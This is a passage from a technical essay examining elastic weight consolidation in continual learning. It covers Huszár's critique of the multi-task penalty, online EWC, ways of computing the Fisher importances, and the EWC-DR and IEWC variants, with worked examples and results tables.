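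The replication did reveal a problem with the early-stopping rule. To give dropout the best possible chance, Kirkpatrick and colleagues stopped training on a task when the validation error over all permutations seen so far had risen for more than five steps, then restored the weights with the lowest error. When Loke and colleagues applied this rule, training on most tasks effectively ended after two passes because the network had begun to forget earlier tasks, not because it was overfitting. The rule therefore limits forgetting by itself, and it needs validation data from every old task, which a real continual learner may not have.

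### Do the tasks share weights?

A network that remembers ten tasks might give each one its own weights, or it might reuse the same weights for several. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this by comparing the Fisher matrices of two tasks. They scaled each matrix so that its diagonal summed to 1 and computed a distance d between them, called the Fréchet distance. The overlap is 1 − d². For diagonal matrices, this simplifies to

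overlap = Σ √(F₁ᵢ F₂ᵢ)

where F₁ᵢ and F₂ᵢ are the scaled importances of weight i for the two tasks. The overlap is 1 if the importances are proportional and 0 if no weight matters to both tasks. With importances of (100, 1) for one task and (1, 100) for the other, it is about 0.20.

The experiment used a network with six hidden layers of 100 units and measured the overlap in each layer. When the two tasks differed only in an 8 × 8 square of shuffled pixels at the centre of the image, the overlap was high in every layer. When the square was 26 × 26, nearly the whole image, the early layers had little overlap, but the layers near the output still had a lot. This makes sense because shuffling the pixels didn't change the ten digit labels.

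In Zenke and colleagues' two-layer network, a penalty like EWC's prevented strong correlations between the weights' importances for different tasks in the second hidden layer. They interpret this as the network using different weights for new tasks. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but both can be true because their measure tracks how much each weight's movement reduced the loss during training, while the Fisher measures how sensitive the finished network is to the weight. A new task can depend heavily on an old weight without changing it.

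### Ten Atari games

The reinforcement-learning test was much harder. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the future reward of each possible action, to play ten Atari games with one set of shared weights. They drew the games from a pool of 19 that a separate DQN could learn to play at human level within 50 million frames. The agent played one game at a time for long periods, in random order, and could return to earlier games. They repeated the experiment for ten sets of games, with four random seeds each.

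A score of 0 on a game meant playing no better than chance, and 1 meant human level. A cap of 1 per game kept a high score on one game from offsetting forgetting on another, and made the maximum total 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1, so the agent never played more than one game well at a time. With EWC, it learned to play several, but its total was lower than that of ten separate DQNs.

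The penalty was only one part of the agent, which also had:

- a separate replay buffer of recent experience for each game, so that it could learn each game from its own stored data
- game-specific biases and gains (multipliers) for the units in every layer
- a module that recognised the current game from the screen
- about four times as many weights as the standard network

The game-specific parameters let the agent adjust every layer to the current game without changing the shared weights, which probably made it much easier to prevent forgetting with the penalty. Replacing the recognition module with each game's true label helped only modestly. None of the reported curves shows EWC with the separate buffers or the game-specific parameters removed, so it isn't clear how well it would have done without them.

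EWC protected a game only after the agent had played it for 20 million frames, and the scores with and without EWC began to diverge when the agent returned to protected games. This shows that an agent can build up skill over repeated visits, which is easier than remembering a game it will never practise again.

A single λ of 400 also protected some games more strongly than others for no good reason, because the Fisher's overall size differs from game to game. *Progress & Compress* (2018) points this out and rescales each task's Fisher to give the tasks equal influence. The rescaling is sensible engineering, but it discards the absolute precision, which in the Bayesian derivation measures how much the data revealed about the weights.

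*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging test. An agent was trained to park a simulated car in four kinds of parking space, one after another. The training used PPO, an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience, with a version of EWC that merges the penalties from different tasks. Without EWC, the success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 90 percentage points by the end of training. With EWC at its best settings, it still fell by 76. However, the paper reports results only for values of λ from 0.5 to 10, and a much larger value might have protected the old tasks better but made the new ones harder to learn.

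### What happens when noise moves the weights?

To find out why EWC performed worse than ten separate networks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on one game, such as Breakout, and added random noise to its weights while it played. If the Fisher information measures importance correctly, noise in the less important weights should do little harm to the agent's performance.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" compared three kinds of noise added to the weights of networks trained to play games. Noise spread evenly over all the weights did the most damage. Noise of the same overall size did less damage when it was larger in weights with a small Fisher value, which EWC leaves freer to change. This pattern held for every game tested, and it shows that the diagonal of the Fisher contains information about which weights matter.

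The remaining kind of noise lay only in directions where the Fisher was zero. Under the approximation, it should have had no effect, but it did as much damage as the noise shaped by the Fisher. Some weights that EWC leaves free are therefore important to the old task.

One likely reason is that the Fisher describes only very small changes to the weights. Suppose a hidden unit outputs zero for every example because its weighted input is always negative. Small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the network's output, so their Fisher values are zero. A larger change can switch the unit on and alter the output. The Fisher also comes from a limited sample (100 small batches per game in the ten-game experiment), so it can miss situations that occur rarely in play. The noise test can't distinguish between these causes.

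Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that their method "under-estimates parameter uncertainty", but in these directions the Gaussian overestimates it. A Fisher value of zero means zero precision, so the approximate posterior is too wide. A larger λ can't fix this, because zero times any λ is still zero. Restoring the dropped α would at least give every weight some protection.

In the two-weight example, suppose the second weight's true importance is 25, but the Fisher estimate is 1. EWC still moves that weight to 0.09, and the loss on task A rises by 10.7 instead of 0.83.

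## What should the penalty be after more than two tasks?

When EWC trains on a second task, it has one set of old weights to use as an anchor. On a third task it has two, from the end of task A and the end of task B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues write that EWC then penalizes distance from each set separately. Huszár argues that Bayes' rule leads instead to a single penalty, anchored at the most recent set.

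### Repeating the Laplace step

A diagonal penalty treats each weight separately, so one weight is enough to follow the argument. Let h_A be the precision that task A's data contribute to it, which in EWC is λ times the Fisher value, and let ŵ_A be its value after task A. With the prior kept, training on task B minimises

L_B(w) + ½(h_A + α)(w − ŵ_A)²

and ends at ŵ_B. Task C calls for the posterior given both A and B. Task A's data are gone by then, so the function above is the best remaining description of that posterior, and Huszár applies the Laplace approximation to it. Its slope at ŵ_B is zero. The penalty has curvature h_A + α everywhere, and the loss on B adds about h_B. The objective for task C is therefore

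L_C(w) + ½(h_A + h_B + α)(w − ŵ_B)²

Each later task adds its own importance to the total and moves the anchor to the newest weights. The old anchor is no longer needed because the penalty pulled the weights towards ŵ_A while the network learned task B, so ŵ_B already reflects task A's data.

EWC with separate penalties minimises a different function:

L_C(w) + ½h_A(w − ŵ_A)² + ½h_B(w − ŵ_B)²

The total stiffness is the same apart from the missing α, but task A now pulls on the weight twice, directly through ŵ_A and indirectly through ŵ_B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that the sum of two quadratic penalties is also quadratic, so a program can store just one. This saves memory, but task A still counts twice, because the merged penalty is anchored at an average of ŵ_A and ŵ_B instead of at ŵ_B.

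### Three tasks and one weight

Let the losses on tasks A, B and C be ½w², ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 2)², with no prior. All three have curvature 1, and their optima are 0, 1 and 2. Their sum is minimised at w = 1.

Both versions of the penalty give 0 after task A and 0.5 after task B. For task C, the single penalty has precision 2 and anchor 0.5, so the weight ends at the joint optimum:

(2 × 0.5 + 2)/3 = 1.0

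The separate penalties have anchors 0 and 0.5, each with precision 1, and give

(0 + 0.5 + 2)/3 = 0.83

Since 0.5 is the average of A's and B's optima, the effective weights on the three tasks are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. Adel writes the posterior after any number of tasks as the prior multiplied by one likelihood per task, so the weights should be equal. Here A counts one and a half times and B half a time.

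A product is also the same in any order, so the exact answer doesn't depend on the order of the tasks. But with separate penalties, learning the tasks in the order C, B, A gives 1.17 instead of 0.83.

The distortion gets worse in longer sequences. If all tasks have the same curvature, the k-th task has 1/(k(k + 1)) of the total weight once another task follows it, so the first task's share stays at half however many more are added. The newest of T tasks has its proper share, 1/T. After ten tasks, the first has 45 times as much weight as the ninth.

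Huszár adds that a larger λ for later tasks can partly offset this bias, so the bias may go unnoticed in experiments that tune each λ automatically. In the three-task example, the penalties at task C weight the tasks equally only when their strengths are 0 for A and 2 for B, which is the single penalty again.

### Counting the prior once

As with two tasks, leaving weight decay on during task B counts the prior twice, and each later task adds another copy.

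In the one-weight network with prior precision 1, the exact posterior after tasks A and B had mean 0.8 and precision 5. If task C adds two examples whose targets average 5, the exact posterior mean becomes (5 × 0.8 + 2 × 5)/7 = 2.0. But if weight decay stays on throughout and the penalty absorbs it after each task, the prior is counted three times. Its precision grows to 3, and the weight ends at 14/9, or about 1.56. After a hundred tasks, the prior would be a hundred times as strong, without any new evidence about how large weights tend to be.

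Decay should therefore stop after the first task, provided that the penalty includes α. Weights that task A didn't use need no special treatment, because decay would have taken them to zero, where the penalty on each is centered and equals ½αw², the same as the original L2 penalty. The exception is new output units, which still need ordinary decay when they first train.

### Correct anchors for separate tasks

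Separate penalties do have a use, because they allow a learner to replace what it stored about one task without touching the rest. To get them, we can split the single penalty into parts. Let S_T = α + h₁ + … + h_T be the total precision after T tasks. The anchors a_t must satisfy

½S_T(w − ŵ_T)² = ½αw² + ½ Σ h_t(w − a_t)² + constant

The w² terms already match. Matching the terms in w gives S_T ŵ_T = Σ h_t a_t, with the sum running over all T tasks. The same equation held one task earlier, and subtracting it leaves

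a_T = (S_T ŵ_T − S_{T−1} ŵ_{T−1})/h_T

where the second term is zero for the first task. In the three-task example, the anchor for B is (2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0)/1 = 1, which is B's own optimum. In the one-weight network with a prior, the anchors for A and B are 3 and −1, their two maximum-likelihood estimates. So separate penalties are correct if each is centred where its task alone would put the weight. EWC centres them on the compromises that the network reached along the way.

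Huszár's preprint gives the same construction, but with two slips in the constants. The prior term is missing a factor of ½, and the formula for the anchor divides by the Fisher value instead of λ times the Fisher value. In the one-weight network, with λ = 2 and a Fisher value of 1, the printed formula gives 6 for task A's anchor instead of 3.

The corrected anchors can lie far from the trained weights. If the earlier total precision is 50, the new task contributes only h_T = 0.01, and the weight has just moved by 0.1, then the new anchor a_T is 500 units away. The pull is still reasonable because the small h_T multiplies the large distance. Storing the product h_T a_T is safer than storing a_T.

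Huszár suggests that these penalties could also track how much the loss on each old task has risen. At the joint optimum w = 1, the corrected penalty for B is zero, as it should be, while a penalty centred at 0.5 would be 0.125.

### Going back to old data

A single pass through the tasks never repairs its early approximations, even though each Gaussian describes the loss around weights that the network has since left. Smola, Vishwanathan and Eskin, in *Laplace Propagation*, describe a way to repair them. Their method applies to any posterior that is a product of factors, such as a prior and one likelihood per task:

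1. Start with a quadratic approximation to the negative logarithm of each factor.
2. Pick one factor and discard its approximation. Minimise the exact negative logarithm of that factor plus the approximations of all the others.
3. Expand the exact function to second order around the new minimum, and store this as the factor's new approximation.
4. Repeat with other factors until every minimisation gives the same weights.

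Smola and colleagues prove that if the process converges, the result is a local optimum of the true posterior. At that point each approximation has the same slope as the factor it replaces, so if the approximate slopes add up to zero, the exact ones do too. The proof doesn't guarantee convergence.

The coin example from earlier shows the gain. Task A was ten tosses with eight heads, and the prior on the log-odds had precision 1. Suppose task B is ten more tosses with two heads. Half of all 20 tosses are heads, so the exact MAP estimate of the log-odds is 0. The single pass gives −0.046, a 48.8% chance of heads, because its Gaussian for task A uses the curvature at task A's estimate, 0.90. If we discard that Gaussian, bring back the first ten tosses and minimise again, the estimate is within 0.0001 of zero.

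Smola and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian process classifiers, which are Bayesian models that put a prior directly on functions. They split the data into chunks of roughly 500 examples. The method converged in fewer than three rounds when they updated one chunk at a time, and in fewer than six when they updated all the chunks in parallel. Those problems have a single optimum, so the method may well converge less easily on neural networks.

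Huszár distinguishes between seeing old examples again and seeing new examples from an old task. If the same examples return, the learner must drop their penalty before training on them, or it will count them twice. New examples are new evidence, so the old penalty should stay. Dropping a dataset's penalty requires storing a separate anchor and set of importances for every dataset. It also requires access to the old data again, so it gives up much of EWC's advantage over replay.

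### Online EWC and its decay factor

*Progress & Compress* keeps the single penalty but lets old importances fade, and calls the result online EWC. If H is the running total of importances, the objective for task T is

L_T(w) + ½γH_{T−1}(w − ŵ_{T−1})²

After training, the total becomes H_T = γH_{T−1} + h_T. The decay factor γ is slightly below 1.

The idea comes from stochastic expectation propagation, a relative of Laplace propagation. It keeps one approximation for all tasks and removes a little of it at every task, so it doesn't need a separate one for each task to remove when that task returns. The learner only has to notice that the task has changed, not identify which task it is. In reinforcement learning, a change in the reward statistics may be enough to detect this.

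The decay also keeps the weights from freezing, as they did in the random-pattern test. Without decay, if all tasks have the same curvature h, the weight moves 1/T of the way towards the optimum of task T, which is only 1% of the way at the hundredth task. With decay, the total curvature levels off at h/(1 − γ), and the weight keeps moving about 1 − γ of the way, or 5% if γ = 0.95.

The table gives the share of five of the tasks in the final weight after ten tasks of equal curvature.

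| Penalty | First | Second | Fifth | Ninth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, no decay | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Separate anchors | 50% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Online EWC, γ = 0.95 | 7.9% | 8.3% | 9.6% | 11.8% | 12.5% |

If every task matters equally and all of them must share this one weight, the first row is right and the weight should move slowly. In a network, the running total is less reliable. *Progress & Compress* points out that a program should recompute each task's Fisher whenever the weights move, but that this is infeasible. A weight can therefore stay stiff because of an old solution the network no longer uses.

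Bayes' rule does not include γ. Using γ, like setting λ below the sample size, treats the old tasks as if they had fewer examples. This makes sense if recent tasks matter more or if old ones will come back.

### How much does the penalty hinder new learning?

*Progress & Compress* uses online EWC in a system with two networks. The active column learns each new task without any penalty and can use features from the knowledge base. The knowledge base then trains to reproduce the active column's outputs, while online EWC protects what it learned from earlier tasks.

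The separation is meant to avoid a problem that was clear on six Atari games. The table gives the score on a new game as a percentage of the score of a network trained on that game alone. For the full system, the table uses the score of the active column, which is reset before each game.

| Method | After one earlier game | After five |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 117% | 98% |
| EWC, separate anchors | 55% | 54% |
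| Online EWC | 53% | 57% |
| Progress & Compress | 127% | 128% |

*Progress & Compress* takes this as evidence that accumulated importances constrain the network too much. The penalty clearly hinders learning, but I doubt that accumulation is the reason, because the damage is just as bad after one game as after five. A penalty that was too strong from the start would better explain these results. The damage also depends on how different the tasks are. With eight similar 3D mazes, training on seven using online EWC helped the agent learn the eighth, though less than training without a penalty did.

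A longer test used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each alphabet as a task. The network went through the whole sequence up to five times. Accuracy is the average over all 50 alphabets.

| Method | One pass | Five passes | Parameters stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 26.2% | 60.7% | 217,000 |
| EWC, separate anchors | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| Online EWC, γ = 0.95 | 70.0% | 79.2% | 446,000 |
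| Progress & Compress, γ = 0.99 | 70.3% | 82.8% | 659,000 |
| One network per alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.68 million |

With γ = 0.95, an alphabet's importances fade to about 8% of their original size by the time it returns 50 tasks later. The decay therefore does roughly what Laplace propagation would do by removing the old penalty. The settings were the ones that worked best after five passes, so the result is weaker evidence about the best γ for tasks that never return.

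### Does the double counting matter in practice?

Kirkpatrick and colleagues responded in a published letter, *Reply to Huszár*, that their penalty is empirically valid. Good results can't make the derivation correct, because the three-task arithmetic holds however well a network performs. Such results could show that the error is often harmless, and there is a good reason why it might be.

Ignoring α, separate anchors add a constant pull of size h_A(ŵ_B − ŵ_A) back towards ŵ_A, which the single penalty lacks. Since training on B ended at a minimum, this pull is exactly as strong as the slope of B's own loss at ŵ_B. In the three-task example the pull is 0.5, and dividing it by the total curvature of 3 gives the gap of 0.17 between the two answers. If ŵ_B suits both A and B, the slope is zero and the two penalties are identical. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect large networks to have many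 such solutions, and to the extent that they are right, the double counting disappears.

The Omniglot results fit this explanation. Separate anchors should have had their largest advantage on the first alphabet, but *Progress & Compress* found no significant difference between them and online EWC in accuracy on that alphabet as the network learned the other 49. Averaged over all alphabets, online EWC was about three points better, but the standard deviations across task orders ranged from 1.9 to 4.7 points, and online EWC had an extra setting to tune. Its lower memory use is a stronger reason to prefer it, although merging the separate penalties would have removed most of that difference.

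In one comparison, separate anchors gave higher accuracy than online EWC when each task had only 500 or 1,000 training steps. *Progress & Compress* made this comparison on five permutations of MNIST, using a small network with two hidden layers of 30 units, deliberately without tuning. With 10,000 steps per task, anchoring to the early weights made the most recent tasks harder to retain, but online EWC still retained the older tasks poorly.

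Incomplete training is a plausible cause of the first result. The single penalty relies entirely on the latest weights being a true minimum, while separate anchors are biased but less sensitive to one bad stopping point. In the three-task example, two thirds of any error in ŵ_B reaches the final weight under the single penalty, but only one third does under separate anchors. With ten tasks, nine tenths of an error in the ninth solution reaches the final weight under the single penalty, and one tenth does under separate anchors.

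Other evidence favours the recursion. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, fit a new Gaussian to the whole posterior after every task, as Huszár recommends. In their experiments, EWC did much worse than even the simple diagonal version of this method. This surprised one of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers, who cited the reply to Huszár and called the comparison "still in debate".

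The single penalty is the better default for a network trained close to convergence, because its derivation is sounder and no experiment on such networks shows a clear disadvantage. Van de Ven chose it for his 2025 comparison of ways to compute the Fisher.

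## How should each parameter's importance be measured?

In the theory behind EWC, each weight's importance is its diagonal entry in the model Fisher, which is the average squared gradient with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The average is over both inputs and labels, and researchers compute each in different ways. Van de Ven grouped the versions he found in published code into five types and compared them.

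### Five ways to compute the diagonal

Let gᵢ(x, y) be the gradient of log p(y | x, w) with respect to weight i, at the weights the network reached on the old task.

1. The exact version covers all N training inputs and every possible label: Fᵢ = (1/N) Σₓ Σ_y p(y | x) gᵢ(x, y)².
2. The exact version on a subset applies the same formula to a random sample of inputs, such as 500.
3. With sampled labels, the program draws one label per input from the network's predictions and squares the gradient for that label. The result is right on average.
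4. With observed labels, it squares the gradient for the label in the training data. This is the empirical Fisher.
5. With squared mini-batch gradients, it averages the observed-label gradients over a batch first and then squares the average.

Van de Ven says that Arslan Chaudhry and colleagues recommended observed labels because the exact version takes a lot of computation and because a well-trained network's predictions approach the true labels. *Affect and Effect* (2026), which tests continual learning on emotion recognition from brain recordings, also uses observed labels, on the grounds that the true Fisher is intractable. But computation is no reason to prefer observed labels to sampled ones, since both need one gradient per example. Van de Ven measured the same total training time for both on CIFAR-10, 817 seconds.

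Papers still commonly compute the Fisher with observed labels. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) even defines it with labels from the data. *AIM* (2026), on visual question answering, estimates the Fisher from a small subset of the training data. It then keeps each weight's largest value across tasks instead of the sum, so that importances don't keep growing.

Squared mini-batch gradients are probably popular because the programming library PyTorch normally returns one gradient for a whole batch. Squaring each example's gradient separately would mean running the examples one at a time. Two widely used continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, square the batch gradient, so van de Ven thinks this is probably the most common version in the literature.

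### Squaring before or after averaging

Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, works out what averaging first does to the result. For random batches of b examples, the expected value is

(1/b) × (observed-label value) + (1 − 1/b) × ḡ²

where ḡ is the weight's average gradient over the whole training set. At a minimum of the loss ḡ is zero, so the importance is b times too small. Take a weight whose gradient is +1 for half the examples and −1 for the other half. Squaring first gives 1. In a batch of 128 most of the gradients cancel, the average is typically about 0.09 in size, and its square averages 0.0078.

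To get the same penalty, λ must then be 128 times larger. Van de Ven indeed found that squared mini-batch gradients needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. (His printed formula adds the gradients within a batch and never divides by b, which would call for a smaller λ, but his results fit an average. He also writes that EWC sets the diagonal of the Fisher to zero, where he means the off-diagonal entries.)

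A factor that is the same for every weight does no harm if λ is tuned, but ḡ isn't always zero. When EWC finishes training on a second task, the gradient of the new loss balances the gradient of the penalty, so ḡ is nonzero for weights whose best values differ between the two tasks. Suppose the per-example gradients of two weights both have variance 1, and their means are 0 and 0.1. Squaring each gradient before averaging gives importances of 1 and 1.01. Averaging over batches of 128 before squaring gives 0.0078 and 0.0178, so the second weight counts more than twice as much as the first.

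### Does the choice affect accuracy?

Van de Ven ran each method 30 times on Split MNIST and on CIFAR-10 split in the same way, with a separate output layer for every task. The table shows each method's average test accuracy with its best λ.

| Importance from | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 99.12% | 84.91% |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93% | 84.57% |
| Sampled labels | 99.12% | 83.77% |
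| Observed labels | 99.12% | 83.28% |
| Squared mini-batch gradients | 99.11% | 83.38% |
| No penalty | 85.41% | 69.53% |

Split MNIST is probably too easy to reveal differences between the methods. On Split CIFAR-10, van de Ven considers the exact versions substantially better, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The exact version scores 1.63 points higher than the version that uses observed labels, with standard errors of 0.65 and 0.77. If the runs are independent, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors. With a suitable λ, any of the five methods scores about 14 points higher than no penalty.

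The practical case for computing the exact Fisher on 500 examples is stronger. On Split CIFAR-10 it took only a second longer than squared mini-batch gradients and was slightly more accurate. Van de Ven therefore recommends using fewer examples rather than any other shortcut. He also advises researchers to report how they compute the Fisher and not to copy λ from a paper that may have computed it differently.

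### Why well-learned examples nearly vanish

Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and its output z gives the correct class a probability of p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for the correct label and −p for the wrong one. At p = 0.99, the squares of these are 0.0001 and 0.98. The model Fisher weights them by the network's own probabilities:

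0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0099

Nearly all of this comes from the label to which the network assigns a low probability. The observed-label version includes only the correct label and gives 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller.

If one training label in a hundred contradicted the network's prediction, the observed-label version would also average 0.0099. But a large network can often fit all its training labels, so none of them contradict it. Following Kunstner and colleagues, *Affect and Effect* lists conditions under which the two versions approach the Hessian, including that the network's predictions match the true label distribution, and notes that these conditions rarely hold.

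Benzing suggests that a Fisher computed from the observed labels might approximate the Hessian better than the model Fisher does, since the Hessian also uses those labels. In the two-class case, this is wrong for the curvature with respect to z, because the model Fisher matches that curvature exactly, as it did for the coin.

Sampling labels can also miss the unlikely label. If a network is 99.9% sure of each of 500 examples, there is a 61% chance that the program never draws an unlikely label, and the estimate is then 0.000001 instead of 0.001. With the 10,000 examples of a CIFAR-10 task, the program would draw about ten unlikely labels. The estimate would still be noisy, which may be why sampled labels did slightly worse than the exact version on CIFAR-10.

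With observed labels and batches of 128, the importance of an example at 99% confidence is too small by a factor of about 99 × 128, or nearly 13,000. If Loke and colleagues computed the Fisher this way in their replication, that would be enough to explain their λ of 10,000 to 20,000.

Retuning λ can't correct the balance between examples, though. With observed labels, an example at 90% confidence counts 100 times as much as one at 99%, whereas under the model Fisher it counts 9 times as much. If an example is mislabelled and the network gives its label a probability of 1%, using observed labels makes it count about 9,800 times as much as the one at 99%.

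### Is the small value an error?

The observed-label value of 0.0001 is wrong if the aim is to approximate the posterior. The model Fisher's 0.0099 is the correct curvature at z = 4.6, the output that corresponds to 99%. A well-learned example does constrain small changes in the weights very little.

Further away, the loss is much steeper. If training on a new task moves z from 4.6 to −4.6, the network gives the correct class a probability of only 1%, and the loss on the example rises by 4.6. A quadratic with curvature 0.0099 predicts a rise of 0.42, and one with curvature 0.0001 predicts 0.004. Raising z above 4.6 doesn't increase the loss. As in the coin example, a symmetric Gaussian can't describe this asymmetry.

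Weight decay limits the problem if the importances are computed correctly. Suppose a single weight w is the output z for 1,000 examples, all with the same label, and the prior precision is 1. The MAP estimate is w = 5.2, where the network is 99.5% confident. The correct precision from the data is then 5.2, which is still useful, whereas summing the squared gradients for the observed labels gives only 0.03.

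Yin, Sun and Wu (2025), in *Unbiased Online Curvature Approximation for Regularized Graph Continual Learning*, trace a similar problem to new classes. After a task with classes 1 and 2, the network gives almost no probability to classes 3 and 4, so the Fisher contains little information about how the four classes compare. They propose recomputing the Fisher at the current weights while the network learns the next task. In class-incremental tests on three graphs, such as networks of scientific papers, this raised accuracy from about 18% to 47% on one graph and from at most 24% to 35% on another, but made almost no difference on the third. Because the new Fisher comes from the new task's data, it may miss weights that matter only to the old task. The method also averages the old and new weights after each task, which by itself reduced forgetting considerably.

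Yin and colleagues also compared EWC using observed labels, sampled labels and the network's most probable label. All three gave accuracies between 11% and 24%. With five or six equally large tasks, a network that knew only the latest task would score at most about 17% to 20%, so this comparison is weak evidence about which labels are best.

### EWC-DR reverses the logits

Liu and Chang (2026) propose a simple fix called EWC-DR in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*. After training on the old task, they flip the sign of every logit (the raw score for a class before conversion to probabilities), then compute squared gradients with the observed labels as usual. The flip turns a confident correct prediction into a confident wrong one, so its gradient is large. They flip the logits only to calculate importances, not during training.

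In the two-class case, flipping the sign of z has the same effect as swapping the label, so the importance is p², or 0.98 at 99% confidence. This is the wrong-label term of the model Fisher without its weight of 0.01. It's also the squared slope of the loss at the mirrored output, z = −4.6, where the loss is steep. EWC-DR thus measures what could happen if the answer flipped. That is reasonable to protect against, but the importance is no longer the precision of a posterior.

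Liu and Chang argue that with more classes, the correct class dominates because the reversed probabilities of the other classes stay small. But those probabilities must add up to nearly 1. If the logits are 5 for the correct class and 0, 0 and −5 for the others, reversal gives the last class a probability of 0.99, and its output weights get almost the same importance as those of the correct class.

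The measurements in the supplement to *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* are less extreme. For images of one CIFAR-100 class, the importances of the correct class's output weights summed to 41.38, and those of the next highest class to 11.12. With ordinary EWC, the sums were 0.22 and 0.14.

Liu and Chang tested the method on class-incremental learning without stored examples. The table gives final accuracy over all classes after the network learned half the classes and then the rest in ten equal tasks. Synaptic intelligence and memory aware synapses, in the middle rows, measure importance differently, as explained below.

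| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-Subset | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 11.53% | 5.76% | 7.00% |
| Online EWC | 26.36% | 16.12% | 20.03% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 11.33% | 4.80% | 4.04% |
| Memory aware synapses | 29.09% | 13.72% | 15.32% |
| EWC-DR | 44.88% | 58.94% | 31.43% |

The gains were smaller when all the tasks were the same size. On ImageNet-Subset split into 20 equal tasks, EWC-DR reached 17.17% and EWC 5.28%. In a separate test on four tasks that combine images and text, EWC-DR raised average final accuracy from 42.99% to 52.59%, with almost no change in how well the model learned each new task.

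These results show that EWC-DR can work well, but not that better relative importances are the reason. On ImageNet-Subset, the last of the ten tasks has 5 of the 100 classes, so EWC's 5.76% is about what a network would score if it could classify only that task's images, which means its penalty had almost no effect. With the same λ, importances of 0.22 instead of 41.38 would make the penalty on those weights nearly 200 times weaker.

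The supplement's code also squares mini-batch gradients. Gradients of the ordinary loss mostly cancel within a batch at the end of training, but gradients of the reversed loss may not, because the network never minimised it. The supplement reports a search over λ only for EWC-DR, covering 1,000 to 50,000, with the best results between 10,000 and 20,000. Online EWC starts from the same kind of gradients as EWC and did much better, so vanishing gradients can't fully explain EWC's low scores.

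### IEWC starts from behaviour

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, doesn't try to approximate a posterior. He begins by asking what training on a new task should leave unchanged. Suppose the answer is the loss ℓₙ of each old example. A natural penalty is then

(λ/2N) Σₙ (ℓₙ(w) − ℓₙ(ŵ))²

For a small change of weights δ = w − ŵ, the loss on example n changes by about gₙ · δ, where gₙ is its gradient. Substituting this gives

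(λ/2N) Σₙ (gₙ · δ)²

which is EWC's penalty with the full observed-label Fisher, before dropping the off-diagonal terms. The empirical Fisher therefore has a clear meaning even where it is a bad estimate of curvature: it measures how much a small change in the weights would alter the losses on the old examples. If an example is well learned, its loss has almost no slope, and a small change hardly affects it.

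Wiest's improved EWC (IEWC) preserves something else. For each old example, many different outputs would give the same loss. IEWC penalises the distance from the new output to that set of outputs, not the change in the loss itself. Let rₙ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. If the outputs change by Δz, the distance is approximately |rₙ · Δz| / ‖rₙ‖, and the importance of weight i becomes

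(1/N) Σₙ gₙᵢ² / (‖rₙ‖² + τ)

In the two-class case, ‖rₙ‖ is 1 − p, and gₙᵢ is, up to sign, 1 − p times the sensitivity of z to the weight. Without τ, the factor 1 − p cancels and leaves the squared sensitivity of the output, however confident the network is.

The small number τ prevents division by zero when an example is fitted perfectly. Wiest sets it to 1% of the median ‖rₙ‖². If the typical example has 99% confidence, an example with 99.99% confidence keeps only about 1% of its full weight, so the very best-fitted examples again contribute almost nothing.

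The table shows how much one example contributes in the two-class case if z changes one for one with the weight. In the last column, the network assigns the observed label a probability of only 1%, as it might for a mislabelled image.

| Measure | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Fisher, p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.001 | 0.0099 |
| Observed labels, (1 − p)² | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.98 |
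| EWC-DR, p² | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.0001 |
| IEWC without τ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wiest takes the same normalisation from the improved empirical Fisher, a 2024 optimisation method, and derives it in a new way, from behaviour. For squared error with one output, it produces the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the precision that the Laplace approximation uses for the data when the noise variance is 1. The result therefore has a posterior interpretation in regression, but not in classification, where it omits the factor p(1 − p).

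### How well do the repairs work?

Wiest tested these penalties in several domains, and the table covers the three where the tests included EWC-DR. ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions of 200 kinds of object. TRACE is a sequence of language tasks. In VOC 15–5, a network must mark the image regions that belong to each class, and the score measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap.

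| Method | ImageNet-R accuracy | TRACE score | VOC 15–5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 28.96% | 57.60% | 9.17% |
| EWC, observed labels | 59.81% | 59.72% | 9.46% |
| EWC-DR | 56.87% | 59.72% | 30.80% |
| IEWC | 63.32% | 59.38% | 46.78% |

In Wiest's experiment on ImageNet-R, EWC-DR scored 3 points lower than EWC, the method it is meant to repair. Liu and Chang found large gains for EWC-DR, but they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, while Wiest adapted a pretrained image transformer with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to frozen weights. Wiest also tuned λ separately for each method, choosing 333 for EWC and 3 for EWC-DR. If EWC-DR's advantage in Liu and Chang's experiments came partly from the size of its penalty, this tuning would have removed that part.

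EWC-DR has a large advantage on VOC, even though each method had its own λ. However, the λ chosen for EWC was only 0.111 and gave about the same result as no penalty, so the search may have missed a useful range. Wiest also selected these settings using the same scores that the table reports.

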